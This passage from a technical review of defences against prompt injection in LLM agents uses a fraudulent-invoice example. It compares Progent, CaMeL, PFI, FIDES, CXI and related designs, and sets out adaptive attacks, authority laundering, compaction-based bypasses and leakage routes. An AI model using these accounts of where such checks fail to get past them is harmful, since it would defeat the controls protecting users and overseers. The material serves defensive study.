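Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when Progent kept the first policy throughout. That result is more informative about the architecture, because the model wrote the policy before any untrusted text was available. An attacker cannot change that policy by rewording the email, but can still look for a harmful action it allows and try harder to persuade the agent to take it.

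Attack success was slightly lower than 1.0% when Progent refused every wider policy, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every wider one. For the test with human review, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted transfers and would reject a malicious address. In the invoice case, it is difficult to recognise that the address is malicious.

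### How a model-written policy brings the problem back

The separation condition in the first section requires that the model have no write access to the policy. If Progent accepts every update, text in an email can change the policy by influencing the policy model. Using a separate model to write the rules doesn't prevent this, because both models read the email. Deterministic enforcement doesn't prevent it either, because the software enforces whatever policy it is given.

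*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection to Progent, warning that hostile text in a tool result could lead the update mechanism to relax its rules. If the approver refuses every wider policy, the email can only make the policy stricter. An attacker could then stop legitimate work but not gain a new permission.

Human approval allows more work to continue, but the solver gives the reviewer little help in deciding what to approve. Suppose the first policy allows no payments because the assistant hasn't read any invoices. The model then proposes a rule allowing payment to the registered account after reading a registered supplier's invoice, and a rule allowing payment to the new account after reading the fraudulent one. The solver reports both as wider policies because it checks only whether permissions were added, not whether they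 are justified. A fixed rule that checks the register could distinguish the two cases without a person.

Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval. The share would probably be higher for work whose steps are harder to predict. Monotonic confinement also doesn't guarantee that the first policy was narrow enough, because it only limits later changes to that policy.

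### An independent test on a weaker model

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, paired each task with every attack goal in its group, and ran the whole study three times.

Their adaptive attack tried to get the policy-writing model to add permission for a malicious action by describing it as a harmless, necessary step that was already authorised.

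| | Undefended | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success: office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack: mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise the average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack's gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it, which would hide any success in fooling the policy model. In banking, the task most like the invoice, attack success rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. They describe the change as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3 points). The numbers are too small to show whether there is a real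 weakness.

The defence needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks completed fell by two-fifths. In office work, no attack succeeded even without Progent, yet the share of tasks completed fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. In banking, the share stayed at 31.9%.

This evidence is limited. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools based on the same kind of external enforcement, and their study is not peer-reviewed. It covers one weak model and one handwritten attack template. Some of the lost usefulness may come from having such a small model write policies. Shi and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks of their own with GPT-4o, including an automated search for effective text, and also found only small increases in attack success.

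### Why fixed benchmarks can flatter these defences

Defences inside the model scored well on static benchmarks but did worse once attackers adapted to the defences. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers may also be trusting external checks because of static benchmark results.

An attacker can defeat a detector with any text it misclassifies, but getting past a deterministic check requires changing the policy, finding a route around the check or doing the harm through actions the policy allows. That is plausibly harder, but a benchmark comparison provides little evidence about these routes if it doesn't test them. For the invoice assistant, a fraudster might inflate a registered supplier's bill or send finance a convincing explanation for the new account. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the rights needed for the task.

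Narisetty and colleagues propose a broader test in which the attacker knows the policy and optimises the text against it. The attacker would also try to forge the labels showing where data came from, persuade the people who approve actions, and exploit side channels. Their experiment covers only a small part of this test.

Fixed benchmarks can also make a defence look more useful than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. One task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a named file. It is predictable from the request that the agent will read the file and then send money, so a policy can allow those two tools at the start. However, the policy cannot restrict the payment to the right account until the account details are obtained from the bill or some other record.

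AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life that are more open-ended than those in AgentDojo. They take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5, and involve more tools. Some of the text the agent reads contains legitimate instructions that it must follow to finish the task. *AutoDojo* (2026) classes only 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. Another 30 leave some of the arguments open, and 12 leave the action itself open.

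| Agent's model | Tasks completed without attack: undefended | With Progent | Attack success: undefended | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.33% | 6.67% | 37.80% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.67% | 25.00% | 20.61% | 1.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.00% | 13.33% | 11.89% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.00% | 3.33% | 11.91% | 0.52% |

With GPT-4o, Progent kept attack success low, but the agent completed only about one task in fifteen. Li and colleagues explain that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Its errors accumulated over long tasks until it blocked nearly every useful tool. CaMeL, which fixes a program from the user's request before reading untrusted data, completed none of the tasks with any of the four models.

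These results don't show how Progent would perform against a determined attacker, because AgentDyn also uses a fixed attack template, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is relatively weak. They told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so the figures describe unattended work. The results were published in February 2026, before Progent's May revision. DRIFT, a competing defence developed by some of the AgentDyn researchers, did better, completing 30.00% of the tasks with GPT-4o.

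The invoice assistant has a narrower job than these agents, so its company can write most of the important rules in advance. Its tests should still include ordinary invoices that change its plan, such as one in a foreign currency or one that refers to a credit note. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside blocked attacks. For the company, that means counting how many legitimate invoices the assistant pays without help and how many it sends to finance unnecessarily.

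## How can untrusted content inform an action without authorising it?

The invoice assistant has to use untrusted content, because the payment depends on the amount, invoice number and supplier's name in the email. But if the same email contains the line "finance has already approved this account", that line must have no effect on whether the payment is authorised.

A check on the tool and its arguments can't make this distinction, because a payment call with €4,200 and a well-formed account number would look the same if finance had typed the details. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent has this gap because it doesn't track where a call's arguments came from. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls the resulting failure authority laundering, in which a value that should only be evidence is used to choose, trigger or approve an action. In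 all 192 of the paper's scripted cases, software that checked only the format of each tool call let an unauthorised action through.

The general remedy is information-flow control. Software labels each piece of data by its source, carries the label along as programs and models use the data, and checks the labels just before an action takes effect.

### Biba's rules and Denning's lattice

Two ideas from the 1970s underlie this. Biba's 1977 model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. In Narisetty and colleagues' summary, a program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. When the assistant's model reads the supplier's email, the first rule lowers it to the email's level. A payment needs a higher level, so the second rule prevents the model from authorising one.

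Denning's 1976 paper arranges labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two integrity labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted:

$$T \sqsubseteq U, \qquad T \sqcup U = U.$$

The label of a result is the join of the labels of everything that went into it:

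$$\ell\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big) = \ell(x_1)\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell(x_n).$$

Untrusted is the larger label in this notation, so combined data is untrusted if any part of it is. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) gives the example of an internal file of clinical notes merged with a file from an outside database. The merged file is untrusted, even though half of its text came from the user.

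A label can also be the set of people who might have written a value. The join of two labels is then their union. The same method protects secrets if the label is the set of people allowed to read the value. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

These rules become very strict when applied to language models. Any part of a model's input can affect its output, so the safe choice is to label the output with the join of the labels of everything in the context. Once the email is in the context, every word the model writes is labelled untrusted, including words copied from the user's instructions. Costa and colleagues mention newer methods that identify which messages influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, which can give the output a less restrictive label.

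### The labels on one invoice

Suppose someone in finance tells the assistant to pay this week's supplier invoices. The assistant reads the email with the new bank details and looks up the company's own records.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Finance | T |
| The €5,000 limit | Company policy | T |
| Invoice number, supplier's name and amount | Email | U |
| The new account number | Email | U |
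| "Already approved" | Email | U |
| Delivery status | Warehouse record, found by the emailed invoice number | U |
| The account on file | Supplier register, found by the emailed name | U |
| The payment call | All of the above | U |

Staff wrote the records of the delivery status and the account on file, but the labels on those values also depend on how the assistant retrieved them. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, the label on a tool's result is the join of the labels on the data it read, the call itself and the call's arguments. The email cannot change what the register contains, but it can determine which entry the assistant retrieves. Santos-Grueiro likewise distinguishes between where the bytes of a value came from and what influenced the choice of that value.

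If payments require a trusted call, the company can now pay nobody, so something has to endorse the values it needs. Endorsement changes a label from U to T, and ordinary software can do it under a rule the company wrote in advance. For a routine invoice, the payment program would work like this:

1. It looks for the invoice number in the purchasing records. If there is an open order, it takes the supplier's identity from that order instead of the email.
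2. It compares the proposed account with the account on file for that supplier. If they match, it endorses the account.
3. It checks that the warehouse has recorded the delivery and that the amount is at most €5,000. If so, it endorses the amount for this payment.
4. It looks for any approval it needs in finance's own records. No rule endorses an approval written in an email, so "already approved" stays untrusted and no guard reads it.

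The second step fails for the invoice with the new account, and the case goes to a person.

### Hiding the email from the model that plans

The strictest designs keep untrusted text out of the planning model. One is the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As Costa and colleagues describe it, one model plans and calls tools, but it receives only the names of variables that contain untrusted text, not their contents. A second, quarantined model processes the text and has no tools. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner calls the quarantined model to write the summary, receives a name such as `#summary_0`, and passes that name to the messaging tool, which receives the actual text.

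Willison described his pattern but did not test it. Wu and colleagues built a related system, f-secure, in which the planner may also read results from trusted sources. The planner writes each step in a fixed format with fields for the tool, its input and its output. A security monitor replaces each untrusted item in the results with a reference. If a search returns two emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the planner can read only the colleagues' emails.

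Wu and colleagues present a theorem that untrusted data cannot alter the plan. For a request $q$ and two collections of information $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ with the same trusted part, every plan $\pi$ is equally likely:

$$\Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_1] = \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_2].$$

The tests of f-secure used GPT-4 Turbo and covered three scenarios. In the first, a hostile email about budgets contained an instruction to forward private figures. SecGPT, an earlier system that isolates applications from one another, sent the figures to the attacker, while f-secure kept the email away from its planner.

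The theorem protects the sequence of steps but not the values in them. For the invoice, f-secure could produce the plan "read the email, extract the account and amount, pay that amount to that account" without showing the planner the email. This plan would pay the fraudster even though the fraudster hasn't changed it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may still influence the data being processed.

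CaMeL addresses this by checking the provenance tag on each value when a tool is about to use it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Hiding text also rules out tasks where the next step depends on what the text says. Policies written in advance have the same limitation. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response, both written with variables, would be correct whatever the tools returned. Sending three emails to a colleague is data independent, but "do the tasks in my to-do list" isn't.

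### Letting untrusted text through with permission

PFI, the system described in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025), allows such tasks if the user agrees. It has a trusted agent with the user's full rights and an untrusted agent with few or none. The trusted agent sees labels such as `#DATA0` in place of untrusted text, and can ask the untrusted agent to extract a date or an address from that text.

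PFI alerts the user when the trusted agent passes untrusted data to an operation that the untrusted agent could not perform itself, such as sending an email. It also alerts the user when the trusted agent requests to read untrusted text as instructions, such as an installation guide from the web. If the user approves a request to read text as instructions, PFI treats the text as trusted and adds it to the trusted agent's context.

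Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo and on operating-system tasks from another benchmark, AgentBench. They added attacks that contain no instructions, only false data such as a phishing link. Their main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completed without any attack succeeding.

| Agent | AgentDojo | AgentBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 12.37% | 0% |
| f-secure, rebuilt for the test | 40.21% | 10.53% |
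| PFI | 61.86% | 68.42% |

The undefended agent completed 81.44% of the AgentDojo tasks, but attacks succeeded in most of them. f-secure stopped injected instructions but not false data, as its theorem would suggest. Kim and colleagues built their version of f-secure by disabling parts of PFI, so the comparison is better evidence of what those parts add than of how the original f-secure would perform.

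With PFI, attacks succeeded in 0% of tasks for all four models tested, but the scoring counts an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system raises an alert. An agent that asked about every tool call also scored 0%. The result shows that PFI raised an alert wherever one was needed, but it does not show whether users would have refused.

PFI took 63% longer than the undefended agent on AgentDojo and used 91% more tokens. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the undefended agent completed but PFI didn't, and traced 76% of the failures to the trusted agent mishandling references, often by using an invalid one. Training models to work with references might recover some of these tasks.

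### Letting through only small answers

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, can let some untrusted information through without asking anyone. It hides a value only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted, so the planner still sees ordinary trusted results. The planner can also put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the type of the answer. FIDES adds the type to the label, and orders types by how much information they can carry:

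$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[a,b,c] \sqsubseteq \text{string}.$$

A policy might let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important action because it carries only one bit, but block untrusted free text from doing so. It can also set different rules for different arguments of a tool. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message. The company could likewise require a trusted payee and accept an untrusted payment reference.

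Limiting the size of an answer makes it hard to hide an instruction in it, but doesn't make the answer safe to act on. "Has finance approved this account?" needs only a yes or no, but a false "yes" releases €4,200. "Does this email mention new bank details?" is much safer to ask if a "yes" can only send the invoice to finance. Several small answers together can also carry more information than each one alone. Ten yes-or-no answers can encode 1,024 choices, enough to pick any one of a thousand suppliers.

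On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3% compared with the basic planner.

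### Checking every field before the action

Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity or CXI, lets the model read and use the email. It puts the control at the other end, in a gate that asks of each field in a proposed action what gave that value the right to be there. Untrusted text can pass this gate in two main forms:

- A typed release is a value that trusted code has checked for one particular field. A model may suggest the value, but only the trusted code can issue the release, and a release for one field is useless in another.
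- Opaque data is text copied as it stands into a field that has no effect, such as a comment. If another agent reads the comment later, the text is untrusted again.

The assistant could therefore copy "already approved" into an internal note on the payment, but the gate would reject the same words in the approval field, which needs a reference to an approval in trusted records. The gate also checks separately whether the action may happen, so a retry request in an email cannot cause a second payment. When the action itself is made from untrusted material, such as a code change that an agent writes from a bug report, trusted code works out exactly what the change would do and authorises only that.

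The protection a typed release gives depends on how the released value is checked. Software can use an account number's check digits to confirm that it is well formed, but the fraudster's account number is well formed too. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes such syntactic checks from checks that look a value up in a trusted source. The account field needs a lookup.

In 400 coding episodes, CXI completed 231 tasks safely (58%), and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 never received authorisation for their effect, and 35 ran but didn't accomplish the task. In another 720 episodes on AgentDojo, no protected action ran without authorisation. The 199 safe completions in those episodes are spread over six test conditions, so they don't measure how useful CXI alone would be.

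In one adversarial set, open-weight models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, so the gate was needed. Adding the field rules to the prompt helped, but the models still proposed unauthorised values in 67 cases, more than one in five.

The zeros depend on correct policies, which are laborious to write. The 24 kinds of action in the evaluation had 149 fields, 85 of them protected. A first audit found 18 mistakes in the policies, nine of high severity. The 18 included approvals expressed in natural language and releases not tied to a single field, which are the errors CXI is meant to prevent. The evidence also comes from one author testing one design, mostly against fixed cases.

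### What the labels miss

Most practical systems track data that a program copies or transforms, but not everything that an observer can infer from the program's choices. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential cash forecast and writes to a supplier only when money is short. The message may contain nothing confidential, but the supplier can infer from receiving it that the company is short of money. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which permits this kind of leak. They consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would essentially forbid any call with a public effect after a call that might have read a secret.

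Refusals and errors also carry information. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks in their own system, one through errors that an attacker can trigger. In general, anyone who can see whether a request went through learns something about the records behind the decision, and can learn more by trying again. The company can reduce this leakage by sending suppliers the same acknowledgement whether it has paid an invoice or held it.

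Failures can also affect a plan. When a step fails, f-secure's planner generates a new one, so a file that causes a failure might change what happens next even if the planner never reads the file. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their threat model, and their theorem is best read with that exclusion in mind.

The labels may also be wrong from the start. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, it gets the user's label. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it, so the system fails open. Broad labels cause similar problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a user might trust messages from coworkers, but a coworker may forward the supplier's email. Kim and colleagues give the user's own calendar as an example of a trusted source, but one of the attacks that Narisetty and colleagues examined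 was in the description of a calendar event.

Even a correct label only records who could have influenced a value. It doesn't show that the model read the invoice correctly.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

Compaction creates a further problem for long-running agents. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the surrounding software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

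This undermines any authoriser that infers an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. Fei and colleagues tested a modified version of Progent that writes a new policy for each request instead of one per session. With one policy per session, the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. In one experiment, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, states a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent.

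When Progent worked from the user's own words, its policy never allowed a payment to the account in the notice. When it worked from the summary, the policy allowed that payment in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with a newer one. In a follow-up run, an agent reading the summary made the bad transfer in 33 of 80 episodes.

A better summariser wouldn't necessarily help. The summarising models in these tests were good at spotting hostile instructions, flagging them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They rarely flagged an account number written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. Let $p_L$ be the probability that an authoriser accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker did. If the authoriser sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

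$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how much the two kinds of text differ statistically. If forged notices of new bank details look exactly like genuine ones, the distance is zero, so the authoriser will accept both equally often and can refuse every forgery only by refusing every genuine notice too.

The solution is to preserve a record of who wrote what. In Fei and colleagues' fix, software attaches a cryptographic tag to each of the user's messages when it arrives and carries the messages unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the authoriser receives the complete, ordered list of the user's messages. If any message is missing, altered or out of order, the authoriser permits no actions. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked episodes in which the agent read the summary. The tests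 replayed benchmark sessions, so the fix has not yet run inside a commercial agent.

CaMeL attaches authority to values instead of to the request, and it let through few attacks after compaction, 3 in 36 banking episodes.

The fix protects only what the user said. A user who asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices hasn't named any account, so a record of the user's words can't supply one. Fei and colleagues accept that when a user leaves a value to a document, that value remains subject to their limit until somebody authenticates the document's source. For the invoice, the supplier register authenticates the source.

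### What a person needs to see before endorsing

When no rule can endorse a value, the remaining option is to ask a person. A question like "Allow payment of €4,200?" doesn't give that person enough information to decide. PFI's alerts show the untrusted value, its source, the argument or action that will use it, and whether the agent will treat it as data or as instructions.

For the new account, finance would need to see at least:

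- the account number in the email, next to the one in the supplier register
- the sender's actual address, and a statement that the email is the only source for the new number
- the invoice, the amount and the supplier that the approval would cover
- a phone number for the supplier from the company's own records.

If the screen also shows the assistant's own summary, the software should mark it as derived from the email. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do not stop misleading text from reaching people, and that CaMeL's scope explicitly excludes this harm.

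Approvals should also be narrow. If finance endorses only "this account for this supplier", the rest of the email stays untrusted. By contrast, when a PFI user approves a text as instructions, the whole text can steer an agent that has the user's full rights. PFI also offers a "Trust Always" option for future data with the same recorded attributes, such as its source. This saves time, but for supplier email it would also cover a message sent after someone broke into the supplier's mailbox.

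Each question takes attention, and people who see many harmless alerts may start to approve them without reading. Costa et al., Kim et al. and Narisetty et al. warn about this approval fatigue. On AgentDojo, PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. On the AgentBench tasks, the figures were 1.05 and 1.84. These figures count alerts and don't measure how people respond to them.

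Kim and colleagues say that PFI has no false positives, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month, ten of them with new bank details. At 1.49 alerts per invoice, finance would answer about 1,490 alerts, nearly all about ordinary invoices. If software endorsed every account that matched the register, and the other routine checks passed, finance would answer only ten. Each of those would justify a phone call, provided the payment program waits for the answer.

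### Tasks that must act on what they read

The invoice is a fairly easy case because the company has its own record of the most dangerous value. A harder case is when a user asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The date, the place and even the decision to act come from the sender. Narisetty and colleagues, who give this example, regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for these defences and say nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

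Limiting some actions makes them less dangerous. If the agent may add an entry only to the user's own calendar, without inviting anyone or opening links, a false meeting wastes an hour at worst. Other actions are hard to limit without defeating their purpose. In Kim and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The user wants the agent to obey a document from the web, and a malicious guide can look just like a real one. PFI can show the user the commands and their source, but a user who needs the agent's help may not understand the commands well enough to judge them.

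A first invoice from a new supplier has the same difficulty, since the register has no entry to compare it with. The phone number on the invoice can't be used to verify the account number, because whoever wrote one also wrote the other. Someone at the company has to confirm the supplier's details through a contact that didn't come from the email before software can check later invoices against them.

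## What happens when the AI's perception is wrong?

Labels record who could have influenced a value, but a model can still misread a document correctly labelled as trusted. Suppose warehouse staff photograph incoming paperwork for a model to read. The model mistakes a supplier's dispatch notice for a delivery note and reports that the goods have arrived. The guard checks whether the goods arrived, finds "yes", and releases €4,200 for goods the company doesn't have.

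As with the "delivered" field in the first section, the guard works perfectly, but in practice the model decides. Let $w$ be whether the goods really arrived and $m$ what the model reports. If the guard learns about the delivery only from $m$, and the other checks pass, then

$$\Pr(\text{pay} \mid w=\text{no}) = \Pr(m=\text{yes} \mid w=\text{no}).$$

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices of €4,200 each for goods that never arrived, and the model wrongly reports delivery for 1% of them. The company makes 10 wrong payments and loses €42,000. Proving the guard's code correct would not change that figure.

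In AAM/5C, the design Goujon presents in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), one layer proposes actions, a policy engine decides and another layer issues the permits. The engine always gives the same answer to the same input, but Goujon concedes that an agent that falsifies the input gets a "deterministic and false verdict". He therefore requires authorisations to rest only on facts that a component other than the agent has attested. The agent's own statements, like the safe labels in a state machine, may only make the outcome stricter.

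The rule is sensible, but its definition of an attested fact is too loose. The definition covers facts that another component "produced or signed", so the model's own report of a delivery would qualify if a service merely signed it. It also includes another layer's assessment of the agent's behaviour, which may be wrong. Goujon acknowledges that the argument depends on those components being intact, and his book reports no measurements.

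### A valid proof of a false claim

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated worlds to study false claims. In its example, an agent receives a message that an expense has been approved. The ledger confirms the approval in the true world but not in the false one. The agent sees the same text in both worlds and cannot read the ledger. It can request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing.

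Because the agent sees the same text, its behaviour cannot depend on which world it is in:

$$\Pr(\text{request} \mid \text{true}) = \Pr(\text{request} \mid \text{false}).$$

A more cautious model makes fewer requests in both worlds, so it also holds up more legitimate payments. The pairs therefore measure how readily a model relies on a claim, not how well it spots false ones.

Zhu and colleagues recorded the model's requests separately from the tool's actions. In one study of 48 tasks, the claim came with an invalid proof of authorisation, which the tool checked before acting.

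| Model | Requested the action in the false world | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

A test that recorded only completed actions would rate the four models as equally safe, while one that recorded only requests would miss the protection the tool provides. As Zhu and colleagues say, the counts of completed actions are zero by design, because the tool rejects every invalid proof and the agent has no other route to the action.

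A valid proof gives a different result. In this system, a proof consists of signed statements tied to a particular claim, action and period. A policy lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is that list, the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to prove a false claim is

$$\kappa = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} |Q|,$$

which is one if a single signature is enough and two if the policy requires any two of three signers. In 80 tasks with Llama, the tool carried out no false-world actions when the attacker had fewer than $\kappa$ signers, and all of them when the attacker had $\kappa$. The proof was valid, and the tool had no means of checking the claim behind it. Llama was the only model to pass the study's eligibility checks, which partly tested for the expected behaviour, so the 100% says little about other models.

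The formula assumes that honest signers never sign an unsupported false claim. The invoice assistant could break that assumption even without an attacker. If the model wrongly reports "goods delivered" and two people in finance each approve the payment after reading that line, both signatures are genuine but rest on the same mistake. Requiring two signatures protects the company only if the signers check the delivery in different ways.

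Better evidence of who sent a claim doesn't help a model judge whether the claim is true, either. In an earlier study of 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave the message an authenticated sender with delegated authority. Claude then chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and the increase was similar when it was true.

### Simplex: a trusted controller behind an untrusted one

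Control engineers worked with untrusted controllers long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Sha and others developed the Simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller that performs well but offers no guarantee, a simple safe controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to the need to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems ran. Simplex is part of the runtime-assurance tradition mentioned in the first section. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach.

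The switching rule works like this:

1. Before the system runs, engineers identify a set of states $R$ from which the safe controller can always keep the system out of danger.
2. At each update, the decision module reads the current state $x$ and the advanced controller's proposed action $u$.
3. It works out every state the system could reach before the next update, written $\mathrm{Reach}(x,u)$.
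4. If all of these states are in $R$, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) puts the same idea in terms of time: the module switches when the system could leave the safe region within the next update period. As a formula,

$$u \text{ goes ahead} \iff \mathrm{Reach}(x,u) \subseteq R.$$

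If the system starts in $R$, every accepted action leaves it in $R$. When a proposed action might take the system out of $R$, the safe controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the advanced controller proposes, as long as the module has the correct value of $x$ and can predict the system's motion. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, notes that the untrusted part may be a neural network or a human pilot.

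A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With ten updates a second, it travels another 2 metres before the next check. If the advanced controller proposes to hold this speed, the module must therefore hand over to the brakes once the obstacle is less than 42 metres away.

The safe controller can be much less capable than the advanced one because it needs only to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. But relying on it may reduce performance. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the safe controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can return control to a neural network and retrain it after an unsafe proposal.

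Payments are easier to handle than cars in one respect, because the company can nearly always hold a payment, although this causes some delay. A moving car has no such neutral action, and even an emergency stop can cause an accident.

### When the monitor uses the same perception

The car's braking rule depends on the distance to the obstacle. If the perception system reports the obstacle as 10 metres farther away than it is, the module starts braking with at most 32 metres left. The car then hits the obstacle at

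$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2\times5\times32} \approx 8.9 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 32 kilometres per hour. If the perception system misses the obstacle altogether, the car doesn't brake at all. The switching rule is correct in both cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use this to distinguish two kinds of guarded system. A system is "assuredly guarded" if engineers have strong grounds to trust a guard that uses no AI for perception or action. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

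A self-driving car is usually "unassuredly guarded", because its guard needs AI to find other vehicles and pedestrians. Even if engineers verify the guard's braking rules, they have no assurance that it will brake for a pedestrian the cameras missed. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They suggest changing the task where possible, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle its own isolated track so that a simple guard is enough. Similarly, the company could require warehouse staff to scan a barcode when goods arrive, so that nobody would need to interpret a photo.

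Another option is to allow for perception errors of a known size. If the distance to the obstacle may be wrong by up to 10 metres, the car can start braking when the reported distance falls below 52 metres. But *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) finds that established filters that work from a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows. It also finds that those requiring an action to be safe for every possible state become too cautious, especially when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle.

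The allowance also has to be large enough. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that estimates the range of perception errors in advance, then uses a measure of risk to pick a state from that range while the car is driving. The method preserved safety in 73% of 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. It failed in scenarios where the estimated range did not fully match the real errors.

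Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If a guard receives the same evidence whether or not the goods arrived, it can make fewer wrong payments only by delaying more genuine ones, as with forged and genuine notices of new bank details. To do better, it needs different evidence. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for runtime assurance, allowing for evidence that partly distinguishes the two situations.

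### What a second source is worth

For the invoice, the company could require a second source, such as the warehouse's stock records, to confirm each delivery before payment. Let $p$ be the chance that the model wrongly reports a delivery, and $q$ the chance that the second source is wrong when the model is wrong. The expected loss on 1,000 invoices for undelivered goods is

$$1{,}000 \times p \times q \times €4{,}200.$$

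Suppose the second source wrongly confirms 2% of these deliveries.

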